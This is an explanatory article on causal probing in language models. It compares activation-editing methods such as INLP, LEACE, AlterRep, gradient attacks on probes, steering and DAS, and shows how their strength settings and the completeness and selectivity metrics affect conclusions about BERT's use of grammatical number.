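# Causal probing of neural networks: how to compare intervention methods fairly and what the results show

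## What is causal probing, and why do its settings matter?

Causal probing is a way to find out which information a neural network uses to produce an output. A researcher picks a property of the input, such as whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural, and changes the numbers inside the network that encode it. The network then finishes its computation with the changed numbers, and the researcher checks whether the output is different. Much of the published work concerns language models and grammar, where a property has a few definite values and a prediction is clearly right or wrong. Researchers can change the numbers in several ways, each with its own settings, and the most important setting is the size of the change.

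### Activations and probes

A language model splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer produces one vector of numbers per token, called an activation. BERT, an older but heavily studied model trained largely to guess blanked-out words, has 12 layers and 768 numbers in each activation. Each layer computes a token's activation from the activations of that token and others in the layer below, so in the upper layers a word's activation depends on much of the sentence around it. The last layer's activation determines the probability of each word in the vocabulary.

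None of the 768 numbers comes with a label saying "plural". To look for number, a researcher runs many sentences through the model, stores the activations, notes for each sentence whether the word in question is singular or plural, and trains a small classifier to predict the one from the other. This classifier is the probe. The model itself stays frozen throughout. A linear probe computes

p(singular) = σ(θ·h + b)

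where h is the activation, θ and b are the weights that training adjusts, and σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Geometrically θ is a direction in a 768-dimensional space: the further an activation lies along it, the more confident the probe is that the word is singular.

A nonlinear probe is itself a small neural network. Researchers disagree about whether to use linear or nonlinear probes, and *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (Davies and Khakzar, 2024) reviews the arguments. A linear probe misses whatever the model encodes nonlinearly, but a very flexible probe, given enough training data, can memorize the answers, in which case its accuracy reflects the probe more than the model.

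Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues found in *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (2022) that linear probes removed nearly all uncertainty about a noun's grammatical number at every layer of BERT. When a verb is blanked out, the number it should have can't be recovered from its position at layer 0, because the blank looks the same in every sentence, but it is almost fully recoverable by about layer 7.

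### Readable information and used information

High probe accuracy shows that someone can read the property off the activation, but not that the rest of the network uses it. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) demonstrates this with a small network that outputs the sum of three numbers, i, j and k. Three hidden units compute i+j, i+j+k and k, and the output adds them with weights 0, 1 and 0. For the input (1, 2, 3), the units hold 3, 6 and 3, and the output is 6. A probe on the first unit recovers i+j perfectly, but changing that unit's value from 3 to 100 leaves the output at 6 because the network multiplies that value by zero.

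Something similar happens in trained models. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) erased six linguistic properties, one at a time, from BERT's last layer and measured how often BERT still predicted the right word. Probes could read all six properties from that layer. They recognized the start of a phrase with 85% accuracy and the end of a phrase with 83%, where always guessing the more common answer gives about 59%. Erasing either property left word prediction accuracy within a third of a point of its original 94%. Erasing a word's coarse part of speech (noun, verb and so on), which a probe could read with 92% accuracy, cut word prediction accuracy from 94% to 62%. Across the six properties, the rank correlation between probe accuracy and the drop in word prediction accuracy was close to zero. Six data points cannot establish much about correlations in general, but they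 are enough to show that probe accuracy is a poor guide to whether a model uses a property.

A model cannot use information that its activations do not contain, so Lasri and colleagues treat extractability as necessary for use but not sufficient. If a linear probe fails, however, the information may still be encoded nonlinearly. Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2026) give an example from grammar in *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs*. A probe may read "plural" from the activation, but this does not show that plurality makes the model predict "run" over "runs". Testing that requires changing the encoded grammatical number and checking whether the predicted verb changes.

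### One experiment from start to finish

BERT should give "opens" a higher probability than "open" in the sentence "The boy with the keys ___ the door", where the blank stands for its mask token. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (Canby, Davies and colleagues, 2024) uses this sentence as its running example and compares six editing methods on it and many similar sentences.

Each of the two nouns in the sentence has a grammatical number (singular or plural). The number of "boy" is the causal property, because an English verb agrees with its subject. The number of "keys" is a non-causal property. It varies from sentence to sentence, and "keys" is right next to the verb, but a model that has learned the grammar correctly should not use it to choose the verb form.

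1. Run the sentence through BERT up to a chosen layer and read the activation at the blank.
2. Take a probe that can read subject number from activations at this layer and position, after training on other sentences. For this sentence it should answer "singular".
3. Use the probe to compute an edit, that is, a change to the activation that turns "singular" into "plural".
4. Put the edited activation in place of the original one and resume the forward pass, so that the remaining layers do their usual work on it.
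5. Compare the probabilities of "opens" and "open" with those from the unedited run.

If "open" now becomes more probable than "opens", as though the sentence had begun with "The boys", then something the edit changed affects the choice of verb, and subject number is the obvious candidate. If the probabilities hardly change, BERT apparently did not rely on subject number at that place. One sentence is weak evidence, so Canby and colleagues used a test set of about 305,000 Wikipedia sentences from a collection that Linzen and colleagues assembled in 2016. Before any edit, BERT picked the right verb form in 98.62% of cases.

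The edit in step 3 is a counterfactual intervention, which replaces one value of the property with another. The alternative is concept removal, which tries to erase subject number so that the activation favours neither singular nor plural. If a model relies entirely on subject number, a perfect counterfactual edit makes it choose the wrong verb every time, and accuracy falls from 98.62% to about zero. A perfect removal leaves the model without the information it needs to choose. If it then falls back on the singular verb, it still scores about 70%, because about 70% of the subjects in the test set are singular. The same reliance on subject number can therefore produce a drop of 29 points under removal and 98 points under a counterfactual edit.

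### Two ways to get the wrong answer

The edit may be too weak. Lasri and colleagues had to erase 26 directions, one after another, before a linear probe could no longer read subject number at the blank in layer 11 of BERT. If an experimenter erases only one, BERT may still choose the right verb using the other 25, and the experimenter would wrongly conclude that it does not use subject number. A large edit can fail in the same way if it points in the wrong direction. Khorasani and colleagues warn that a probe's boundary between singular and plural activations may not match the model's.

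The edit may also be too broad, changing the output because it damages something else. Elazar and colleagues, for example, erased dependency labels, which name a word's grammatical role, such as subject or object. This removed 738 of the 768 directions in the activation, and word prediction accuracy fell from 94.12% to 7.05%. Removing 738 random directions lowered it to 12.31%, so most of the collapse comes from having almost no activation left. Elazar and colleagues still list dependency labels among the properties that matter for word prediction, and they may be right. But when they gave the true labels back to the model and retrained its final part, accuracy recovered only to 73.78%, and they accept that the edit had also removed unrelated information. Their result for coarse part of speech is much more convincing, because the targeted edit lowered accuracy by 32 points while an equally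 large random edit lowered it by fewer than five.

Running the control makes this sort of damage easy to notice, but damage to a correlated property is harder to see. In the agreement data, when another noun comes just before the verb, that noun is plural in about 14% of cases with a singular subject and about 29% of cases with a plural subject. A probe meant to read the number of "boy" can therefore gain a little accuracy by also reading the number of "keys". An edit computed from this probe shifts both, and the experimenter attributes the whole effect to the number of "boy".

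Increasing an intervention's strength makes it more likely to change the target property thoroughly, but also more likely to disturb a property it should leave alone. Canby and colleagues saw this with every method they tried.

### The choices behind a result

Strength is only one of the things an experimenter has to decide, and each of the others can change the verdict as well.

- *Method.* AlterRep, which pushes activations across the boundaries of linear probes, came first of six methods on BERT in the comparison by Canby and colleagues and second to last on GPT-2, so a ranking from one model need not hold for the next.
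- *Strength.* A small setting may leave "opens" in place where a large setting of the same method yields "open" and scrambles the number of "keys" along the way.
- *Probe type.* If the model encodes number nonlinearly, an edit built on a linear probe may miss most of it, and a used property looks unused.
- *Probe regularization*, a penalty on large weights while fitting the probe. For people's birth years in Llama-2-7B, Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, measured an error of 13.7 in the model's predicted decade after edits along the direction of an unpenalized probe, the same as with no edit at all, and 7.1 with a penalized one.
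- *Layer.* An edit in an early layer may have no effect because later layers fetch the same information again from other words.
- *Token position.* Subject number can matter at "boy" and not at the blank, or the reverse, depending on how far the computation has got.
- *Data.* When Lasri and colleagues trained probes on verbs and used them to erase number from nouns, BERT's agreement did not suffer, although erasure with probes trained on nouns did serious harm.
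- *Score.* If an edit lowers the probability of "opens" from 0.9 to 0.6 and "open" stays below that, accuracy registers no change, whereas a measure that compares whole probability distributions registers a large one.

Layer and position made a large difference in experiments by Lasri and colleagues. They erased grammatical number at either the subject noun or the blanked-out verb, one layer at a time, and measured how far BERT's accuracy on agreement fell (0.30 means 30 percentage points).

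| Layer of the edit | 0 | 3 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drop, edit at the subject noun | 0.32 | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Drop, edit at the blanked-out verb | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.09 | 0.29 | 0.33 | 0.23 |

A probe can read grammatical number from the blank almost perfectly at layer 8, but someone who tested erasure only there would conclude that BERT does not use number for agreement. At layer 11, the same kind of edit lowers accuracy by about 33 points. The two edits were similar in strength, erasing 24 directions at layer 8 and 26 at layer 11. General damage does not explain the difference either, because removing equally many random directions lowered accuracy by at most one point at either layer. Lasri and colleagues suggest that the effect depends on when number information moves between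 tokens. On their account, the noun's number has reached other tokens by about layer 8, so erasing it from the noun after that is too late. The blank keeps receiving number information from other tokens until about layer 9, so an earlier erasure there does not last.

Suppose that one method makes BERT switch to the wrong verb in 95% of sentences and another does so in 60%. The first method may be better at changing subject number, or the experimenter may have run it at a high strength and the other at a low one, fitted one probe with a penalty and the other without, or chosen a layer that happens to suit linear edits. How can we tell whether a difference in results comes from the methods themselves or from their settings?

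## How do the intervention methods work, and what does each strength setting control?

We need to know what each setting does to an activation to separate a method's effect from the effect of its settings. Every method below takes an activation h and returns an edited one, and most have a strength setting that controls the size of the edit. Depending on the method, this setting is a count of dimensions, a multiplier, or a limit on how far each coordinate can move.

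The differences between the methods are easier to see in a toy example where an activation has two coordinates instead of 768. The first is 2 when the subject is singular and −2 when it is plural. The second is 1 when the noun next to the verb is singular and −1 when it is plural. "The boy with the keys" then has the activation h = (2, −1).

Suppose also that a linear probe for subject number has learned the weights w = (0.8, 0.6), with no offset. It classifies all four possible activations correctly, but it uses the neighbouring noun as well as the subject. For h, w·h = 0.8 × 2 − 0.6 × 1 = 1.0, so the probe gives "singular" a probability of σ(1.0) ≈ 73%. The weights have length 1, which keeps the formulas short.

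### INLP: erasing one classifier direction after another

The simplest edit subtracts whatever part of the activation lies along the probe's direction:

h' = h − (w·h)w

This is a projection onto the probe's nullspace, the set of activations to which the probe gives a score of zero. In the example h' = (1.2, −1.6), and the probe's answer is 50%. But a new probe, trained on the projected activations, may still be able to read the property. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, therefore repeat the step, a procedure called iterative nullspace projection (INLP):

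1. Train a linear classifier to predict the property from the current activations.
2. Project all activations onto its nullspace.
3. Go back to step 1, and stop after a fixed number of rounds or when no new classifier beats guessing the most common value.

Each new classifier is orthogonal to all earlier ones. For a property with two values, each round removes one dimension, so the rank r equals the number of rounds. For a property with more values, each round can remove one dimension per value.

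Ravfogel and colleagues ran 35 rounds to remove gender associations from GloVe, an older collection of fixed word vectors. A linear classifier's accuracy at separating male-associated from female-associated words fell from 100% to 49.3%. A small neural network still reached 85.0%, so the gender information was erased only for linear classifiers.

INLP needs many rounds because each round removes the direction a classifier happens to use, and the average activations for the property's different values generally still differ along another direction. *LEACE* (Belrose et al., 2023) proves that these averages are equal if and only if no linear classifier can achieve a lower loss than a constant guess, for any convex loss function (the usual kind).

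In the toy example, where plural neighbours follow 14% of singular subjects and 29% of plural ones, the average singular activation minus the average plural one is about (4, 0.3). Removing the component along w = (0.8, 0.6) shrinks that difference to (1.3, −1.7), which a second classifier can still use.

Mean Projection removes the difference between the averages directly. In the example, it turns h into (0.09, −1.14), which deletes almost all of the subject's number and barely changes the neighbour's. Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues introduced the method in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022). They found that one projection blocked linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP and disturbed the similarities between other words less.

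### R-LACE: searching for the subspace

R-LACE (relaxed linear adversarial concept erasure) fixes the number of dimensions in advance and searches for the best ones to remove. Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, write the search as a game between a classifier θ and a projection P that removes r dimensions:

min over θ, max over P, of the total loss when θ predicts the property from Ph

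The algorithm alternates between a gradient step that improves the classifier and a gradient step that changes P to make the classifier worse. Projection matrices of a fixed rank are hard to optimize over because the average of two of them is usually not a projection. R-LACE therefore lets P shrink a direction partially during the search, and on the GloVe vectors the solution was close to a true projection.

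Ravfogel and colleagues advise choosing the smallest r that maximizes the classifier's loss. Beyond that point, the objective doesn't favor any additional direction over another, and a larger r removes more dimensions without increasing the loss.

The same r can remove very different amounts of information in R-LACE and INLP. On a collection of short biographies, a linear classifier predicted the person's gender from BERT's activations with 99.32% accuracy. Removing one dimension with R-LACE cut this to 52.48%, slightly below the 53.52% that comes from always guessing the more common gender. Removing one dimension with INLP only cut it to 98.98%. INLP had to remove about 100 of the 300 dimensions left after an initial compression to have a similar effect, and accuracy at predicting the person's profession then fell from 79.14% to 71.94%, compared with 78.86% after R-LACE with r = 1.

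### LEACE: a formula with no strength setting

LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) needs no search. Belrose and colleagues start from their result about averages and derive the linear edit that equalizes them while changing the activations as little as possible:

h' = h − W⁺PW(h − μ)

Here μ is the average activation. W whitens the activations, rescaling them so that they vary equally in every direction with no correlations between coordinates. P picks out the whitened directions that correlate with the property, and W⁺ undoes the whitening. The formula subtracts the result from h.

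Whitening lets LEACE use correlations between an activation's coordinates to change the activation less than an orthogonal projection would. Belrose and colleagues illustrate this with two independent coin flips, x and z, each worth 1 or −1. The activation is (x, x + z), and z is the property to erase. An orthogonal projection sets the second coordinate to zero, with an average squared change of 2. LEACE sets it to x, which keeps part of the original value but contains no information about z, and the average squared change is only 1.

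LEACE has no rank or multiplier to tune. It removes at most one dimension for a two-valued property, and it removed 17 for 18 part-of-speech tags in BERT. For the same tags, 20 rounds of INLP removed 360 dimensions and still left the tags partly readable. The experimenter must choose the layer, the token position, the sentences used to estimate the averages and correlations, and whether to erase in one layer or in all of them.

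Two edits with the same guarantee against linear classifiers can lead to different conclusions about a model. Belrose and colleagues erased part of speech from every layer of LLaMA 7B, an open language model from Meta, fitting each layer's edit on activations already changed by the earlier edits. With one edit, the model's prediction error rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text. With the other, spectral attribute removal (SAL), an orthogonal projection that is identical to Mean Projection for two-valued properties, it rose to 3.24. Erasing random subspaces of the same size left the error at 0.69. Belrose and colleagues conclude that someone who used only SAL would have overestimated how much the model depends on part of speech.

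The guarantee also covers only the dataset as a whole, so a property that is unreadable across all sentences can still be readable within a subset. Ravfogel and colleagues pointed this out for INLP, using gender among nurses as the example. In an agreement experiment, subject number might remain readable among sentences where the neighbouring noun is plural, which are the sentences of interest. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) adds a separate constraint for each group of examples that share a task label. It also describes a variant of LEACE called SPLINCE, which erases one label while preserving the correlation between the activation and a second label.

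### What the newer erasers change in an old result

Elazar and colleagues used INLP for the amnesic probing experiments described earlier. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated three of those experiments on BERT with all three erasers. The table shows word prediction accuracy in percent after each edit, with the accuracy after removing the same number of random directions in parentheses. Without an edit, accuracy is 94.12%.

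| | Dependency labels | Fine part of speech | Coarse part of speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directions removed by INLP | 779 | 765 | 240 |
| Accuracy after INLP | 8.74 (4.67) | 14.60 (4.86) | 72.95 (90.21) |
| Directions removed by Mean Projection or LEACE | 41 | 45 | 12 |
| Accuracy after Mean Projection | 79.49 (93.98) | 65.39 (93.85) | 86.87 (94.05) |
| Accuracy after LEACE | 86.82 (93.71) | 70.96 (94.01) | 90.18 (93.95) |

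For dependency labels, INLP removed more directions than the activation has dimensions, so some were redundant and almost none of the activation can have survived. Removing random directions did even more harm. The comparison is more informative with 41 directions. Removing the label information then lowers BERT's score by 7 to 15 points, while removing random directions lowers it by less than half a point.

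Removing coarse part of speech still causes a loss, but a much smaller one. Elazar and colleagues reported a loss of 32 points, while the new INLP run gives 21, Mean Projection 7 and LEACE 4. Most of the original loss was probably collateral damage to other information. But the small losses could also be underestimates, because Mean Projection and LEACE leave nonlinear traces of the property that later layers may be able to use. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues add that Mean Projection is sensitive to outliers, since a few extreme activations can shift an average.

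### AlterRep: pushing to the other side

AlterRep turns INLP into a counterfactual intervention. Ravfogel, Prasad and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations*, first run INLP for m rounds and keep the m classifier directions w₁ to wₘ. They split the activation into its components along these directions and a remainder h_N, which is what INLP would have left. They then put the components back with whatever signs the target value requires, multiplied by α. If negative scores mean "plural", the edit toward plural is

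h' = h_N − α Σ |wᵢ·h| wᵢ

and the edit toward singular has a plus sign. (The original paper writes this with a sign function instead of absolute values, but the result is the same.) Setting α to 0 gives back INLP, and α = 1 gives the activation's exact mirror image. Any positive α, however small, is enough to put all m classifiers on the target side, provided that their boundaries pass through the origin. For a probe with an offset b, the mirror is in the wrong place and a small α may not be enough.

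With m = 1 and α = 1, the toy activation becomes (0.4, −2.2). The probe's score falls from 1.0 to −1.0, and its probability of "singular" falls from 73% to 27%. But the first coordinate, which encodes subject number in this toy model, is still positive, so the subject is still singular. The edit changed the probe's prediction mainly by changing the number of "keys". With α = 4, the activation becomes (−2, −4). The subject is now plural, but the second coordinate is four times as far from zero as it ever is in a real sentence.

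In the formula in Canby and colleagues' appendix, each term ends in h, where the original has w. Taken literally, their version adds multiples of the whole activation and so changes everything stored in it. With a single classifier, it would also push an activation that is already on the target side to the wrong side. This is presumably a misprint and not the procedure they ran.

Ravfogel and colleagues built AlterRep to study sentences such as "The skater that the officers love is happy". BERT has to recognize that "is" falls outside the relative clause ("that the officers love") and agrees with "skater". They edited the activation at the blanked-out verb to encode "inside the clause", and tested whether BERT became more likely to choose "are". To keep number out of the edited directions, they trained the classifiers on past-tense sentences, where most verbs don't show number. The edit had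 the effect that grammar predicts only in the middle layers, although probes could detect the clause boundary with over 90% accuracy in every layer above the input embeddings.

AlterRep has two settings. The first, m, is the number of directions it edits, and the second, α, is the size of the edit. Raising m adds directions with weaker and weaker links to the property, and in BERT m = 768 would cover the entire space. The AlterRep experiments used m = 8 and α = 4. Similar values gave similar results, but at α = 8, and to a lesser degree at 6, errors also rose in control sentences where the edit should have had no effect.

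### Gradient attacks on a neural probe

The methods described so far use linear classifiers. Gradient-based interventions use a neural probe, which can follow a curved boundary between singular and plural activations. Canby and colleagues train probes with one to three hidden layers, then apply algorithms from research on adversarial examples, which are images changed slightly to make a classifier fail. Here the algorithms change the activation instead of an image, with the aim of making the probe predict "plural". The radius ε is the most that any coordinate of the activation may change.

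The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step. It computes the gradient of the probe's loss for the target value, keeps only the sign of each coordinate, and moves by ε in the direction that lowers the loss:

h' = h − ε · sign(∇ loss(h, plural))

For the toy probe the gradient is 0.73 × (0.8, 0.6), or about (0.58, 0.44). Both components are positive, so with ε = 1 FGSM moves the activation from (2, −1) to (1, −2). The probe's probability of "singular" drops to 40%, and again the first coordinate has not changed sign. Because FGSM uses only the signs of the gradient, the step doesn't reflect that the probe relies more on the first coordinate than on the second. In a real activation, FGSM moves a coordinate that barely matters to the probe as far as the most important one.

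Canby and colleagues print this formula with a plus sign. That is correct if the loss is computed for the original value, since raising the loss for "singular" is the same as lowering it for "plural". With three or more values, the two versions are no longer equivalent, because moving away from one value does not determine which of the others to move toward.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient after each:

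h_{t+1} = clip(h_t − η · sign(∇ loss(h_t, plural)))

PGD's clipping keeps every coordinate within ε of its starting value. On a linear probe, PGD usually ends up at the same point as FGSM because the signs of the gradient never change. When the probe's decision boundary is curved, PGD can change direction as it recomputes the gradient at each step, whereas a single large FGSM step may land where the original gradient is a poor guide.

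PGD has two extra settings, the number of steps T and the step size η (which Canby and colleagues call α, unrelated to AlterRep's α). These settings can override ε without warning. Canby and colleagues fix T at 40. If η were 0.01, no coordinate could move more than 0.4, so raising ε above 0.4 would have no effect. Eight of the 29 radii they tried, which range from 0.005 to 5, are above 0.4. An η larger than 2ε causes a different problem, because every step then hits the limit and PGD only jumps between corners of the allowed region.

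AutoAttack combines several attacks under the same ε. One is a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. Another, FAB, searches for the smallest change that flips the probe's prediction. Square Attack uses no gradients and instead tries random changes, up to 5,000 of them in Canby and colleagues' setup.

Some methods combine a nonlinear approach with projection. *Shielded Representations* (2023) uses the gradient of a neural probe to move each activation onto the probe's decision boundary, which it treats as locally flat. With a linear probe, this is the same as INLP's projection. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) learns a projection that makes the distribution of activations match across the property's values, and adds a linear eraser because matching alone may leave the averages slightly different. Its rank r is the number of dimensions it keeps, so a larger r means a weaker edit,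 whereas a larger r in INLP and R-LACE means a stronger one.

### Steering vectors

Steering adds the same vector to every activation:

h' = h + c·v

A common choice for v is the average activation for the target value minus the average for the original value. In the toy example, v = (−4, −0.3), so c = 1 turns (2, −1) into (−2, −1.3), which makes the subject plural and barely changes the nearby noun. Mean Projection deletes this same direction, but steering moves every activation along it by a fixed amount, wherever the activation starts. An activation that was already plural, such as (−2, −1), would move to (−6, −1.3).

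What the coefficient c means depends on how the researcher scales v. If v is the raw difference of averages, c = 1 moves a typical singular activation to the typical plural one. Many implementations first shrink v to length 1, and the same edit then needs c ≈ 4.

### Interchange interventions and DAS

An interchange intervention takes the new value from another input instead of computing it. Geiger and colleagues explain the idea with a network that adds three numbers. The hypothesis is that some location stores the sum of the first two. The experimenter runs the network on (4, 5, 6), saves the activation at that location, and inserts it while the network processes (1, 2, 3). If the hypothesis is right, the output is 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. The experimenter checks whether the output matches the predicted sum for every pair of inputs.

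Replacing the entire activation at the blank would transfer everything it contains, including the number of "keys". Distributed Alignment Search (DAS), which Geiger and others developed in later work, replaces only the part that lies in a subspace of k dimensions:

h' = h + P(s − h)

where s is the activation from the other input and P projects onto the subspace. DAS learns this subspace from the outcomes of interventions. It starts with an arbitrary rotation of the activation space, swaps the first k rotated coordinates, runs the rest of the frozen model, and compares the output with the one that the hypothesis predicts. Gradient descent then adjusts the rotation, and the process repeats over many pairs.

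If the other input is "The boys with the keys", with activation (−2, −1), swapping only the component along w = (0.8, 0.6) gives (−0.56, −2.92). Swapping along (1, 0) gives (−2, −1), the activation for a plural subject with plural "keys". If the first coordinate determines the toy model's verb, the second swap shifts its output further toward "open", so training will rotate the subspace toward (1, 0).

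DAS has no multiplier. How far it moves an activation depends on how much the two inputs differ, and its only strength setting is k. At k = 768, it replaces BERT's entire activation. DAS needs pairs of inputs with a predicted output for each pair, whereas the probe-based methods need only labelled sentences.

### Why the settings have no common scale

Comparing the toy results shows that the settings have little in common. The probe assigns a 73% probability of "singular" to the original activation, (2, −1).

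| Edit | Setting | Result | Probe: "singular" | Length of move | Largest move in one coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projection along w (INLP, one round) | r = 1 | (1.2, −1.6) | 50% | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Mean Projection | r = 1 | (0.09, −1.14) | 35% | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| AlterRep | α = 1 | (0.4, −2.2) | 27% | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| AlterRep | α = 4 | (−2, −4) | 2% | 5.0 | 4.0 |
| FGSM | ε = 1 | (1, −2) | 40% | 1.4 | 1.0 |
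| FGSM | ε = 3 | (−1, −4) | 4% | 4.2 | 3.0 |
| Steering | c = 1 | (−2, −1.3) | 8% | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| DAS, correct subspace | k = 1 | (−2, −1) | 10% | 4.0 | 4.0 |

The strength settings are not a common scale across methods, since six of the eight edits have a setting equal to 1 but their lengths range from 1.0 to 4.0. The probe's confidence isn't a common scale either. It is highest after AlterRep at α = 4, which badly distorts the neighbouring noun, and lower after the DAS swap, which produces exactly the activation of a real sentence with a plural subject.

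The rank r is the number of dimensions a projection removes. How far the activation moves depends on the size of its components along those dimensions, which may be large or close to zero. In AlterRep, α multiplies the activation's own components. Along each direction where the sign has to flip, the activation moves by (1 + α) times the size of its component. At α = 4, an activation right next to the boundary therefore hardly moves, while one far from it moves a long way. FGSM moves both activations by the same amount.

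The radius ε is in the same units as the activations. If every activation in a layer were ten times larger, r and α would have the same effect as before, but ε would have to be ten times larger too. Since the typical size of activations varies between layers and models, the same ε can have a different effect in each.

Because ε limits each coordinate separately, the total distance an activation can move also depends on the number of coordinates. If all 768 coordinates move by ε, the total distance is ε × √768, or about 27.7ε. At ε = 0.112, one of the radii that Canby and colleagues tried, this distance is about 3.1. In a model with 4,096 coordinates, the same ε allows a distance of about 7.2. FGSM moves the activation the maximum distance whenever no coordinate of the gradient is zero, while PGD may move it less.

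The effect of a given ε also depends on the choice of axes. If we rotated the toy space so that w lay along one axis, FGSM with ε = 1 would move the activation by 1.0 instead of 1.4, and only along w. The projection and AlterRep edits would not change. LEACE raises a different problem for comparisons because it has no strength setting, so it produces a single result while the other methods produce a range.

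## How can one measure whether an intervention did what was intended?

If BERT still gives "opens" a higher probability than "open" after an edit meant to make "boy" plural, either the edit failed or BERT does not use subject number at the edited location. The output alone cannot distinguish these cases, so the experimenter needs to measure separately whether the edited activation encodes a plural subject.

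*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, lists two assumptions behind amnesic probing. The first is that activations contain the property in a readable form, and the second is that some procedure can remove it without changing other properties. Canby and colleagues replace the second assumption with two measurements. Completeness is how fully an edit achieves the intended change in the target property, and selectivity is how little it changes other properties. Both run from 0 to 1, so they put edits with incompatible settings, such as a radius and a rank, on a common scale.

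### The validation probe

Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring the Reliability of Causal Probing Methods*, another version of the same paper, start from an ideal instrument they call an oracle probe. It returns the exact probability that an activation encodes for each value of a property. For subject number, with "singular" listed first, the probe returns (1, 0) if the activation firmly encodes a singular subject and (0.5, 0.5) if it has no trace of subject number.

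No such probe exists, so Canby and colleagues approximate it with a validation probe. They train this ordinary probe on unedited activations and apply it to edited ones, but don't use it to compute the edits. It is meant to detect what the activation encodes, even where that differs from the sentence. For example, if BERT wrongly encodes the subject of "The boy with the keys" as plural, a good validation probe should predict "plural".

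Canby and colleagues train the interventional probes on 40% of their sentences and the validation probes on another 40%, then test on the remaining 20%. If both kinds of probe learned from the same sentences, they could pick up the same accidental patterns, and an edit that exploited those patterns would look complete. Khorasani and colleagues, who reuse the framework on Llama-3-8B and the much smaller Pythia-70M, also choose the edits' settings on the interventional probes' training sentences, so the test sentences don't affect those choices.

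The validation probe is a neural network with one to three hidden layers, and Canby and colleagues pick the version with the highest accuracy. They prefer a flexible probe because it is more likely to detect any remaining trace of the property.

On the test sentences, the validation probe predicts subject number with 99.4% accuracy but the neighbouring noun's number with only 88.4%. Always guessing "singular" would be almost as accurate for the neighbouring noun, since 81.5% of these nouns are singular. Selectivity is therefore measured with a much weaker probe than completeness. If a probe's predictions hardly depend on the activation, editing the activation will hardly change them, and almost any edit will look selective.

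### Why the probe needs data in which the two properties are independent

A validation probe for subject number should respond only to subject number. If it also responds to the grammatical number of "keys", which is correlated with subject number in the agreement data, an edit that changes only the number of "keys" will appear to have changed the subject's number.

Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) prove in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that a probe can use features of a correlated property even when the target property's own features are enough. They assume a very favourable case, in which some coordinates encode only the target property, others encode only the correlated one, and the target's coordinates alone allow perfect accuracy. A linear classifier that maximizes its margin, the distance from its boundary to the nearest training example, still gives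 the correlated coordinates some weight if they also separate the examples nearest the boundary.

A variant of the toy example shows why. The first coordinate still encodes the subject's number and the second the neighbour's, but the subject's number is now clearer in some sentences than in others. Sentences with singular subjects have the activations (1, 1), (3, 1) and (3, −1), and those with plural subjects have the negatives of these, (−1, −1), (−3, −1) and (−3, 1). The first coordinate alone classifies all six correctly, with a margin of 1. Equal weights of (0.71, 0.71) also classify all six correctly, with a margin of 1.41. A classifier that maximizes its margin will therefore use the neighbour as much as the subject, even though this doesn't improve its accuracy.

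To prevent this, Canby and colleagues train the validation probes on the largest subset of their data in which the two grammatical numbers are uncorrelated and the target property keeps its original mix of singular and plural. From their rounded counts, we estimate that the same rule would keep about 43,000 of the roughly 50,000 test sentences that have a neighbouring noun.

| | Singular neighbour | Plural neighbour | Share of plural neighbours |
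|---|---|---|---|
| Singular subject, all sentences | 31,000 | 5,000 | 14% |
| Plural subject, all sentences | 10,000 | 4,000 | 29% |
| Singular subject, balanced subset | 25,700 | 5,000 | 16% |
| Plural subject, balanced subset | 10,000 | 1,900 | 16% |

After balancing, using the neighbour no longer improves a probe's accuracy, but the proof by Kumar and colleagues depends only on the examples nearest the boundary. Suppose we add a singular-subject sentence at (5, −1) and a plural-subject one at (−5, 1) to the toy data. Half of the neighbours are now singular for both singular and plural subjects, so the two properties are independent. The weights that maximize the margin are still (0.71, 0.71), because the new points lie far from the boundary. Real probes usually stop training well before they reach the maximum margin, which should weaken the effect. Uncorrelated data therefore makes a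 contaminated validation probe less likely but does not rule it out.

### Completeness

To compare the probe's answer with the intended one, Canby and colleagues use the total variation distance between two probability distributions p and q:

δ(p, q) = ½ Σ |pᵢ − qᵢ|

Total variation distance is the amount of probability that has to move to turn one distribution into the other. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. For example, the distance between (0.8, 0.2) and (0.6, 0.4) is ½ × (0.2 + 0.2) = 0.2.

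A perfect counterfactual edit would make the validation probe certain of the new value. Let P̂ be the probe's distribution after the edit and P* the distribution that a perfect edit would produce. Then

C = 1 − δ(P̂, P*)

Since P* puts all its probability on the target value, C is the probe's probability for that value. If an edit toward "plural" leaves P(plural) = 0.9, its completeness is 0.9. For a property with more than two values, Canby and colleagues run one edit toward each alternative value and average the results.

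For concept removal, P* is uniform: the probe should find all k values equally likely. The formula has an extra factor:

C = 1 − (k / (k − 1)) · δ(P̂, P*)

A distribution over k values can be at most 1 − 1/k away from the uniform one. With two values, a removal that does nothing and leaves (1, 0) is therefore only 0.5 away from uniform, and without the factor its completeness would be 0.5. Multiplying the distance by the factor, here 2, lowers the completeness to 0. A removal that leaves (0.7, 0.3) is 0.2 away from uniform, so its completeness is 1 − 2 × 0.2 = 0.6.

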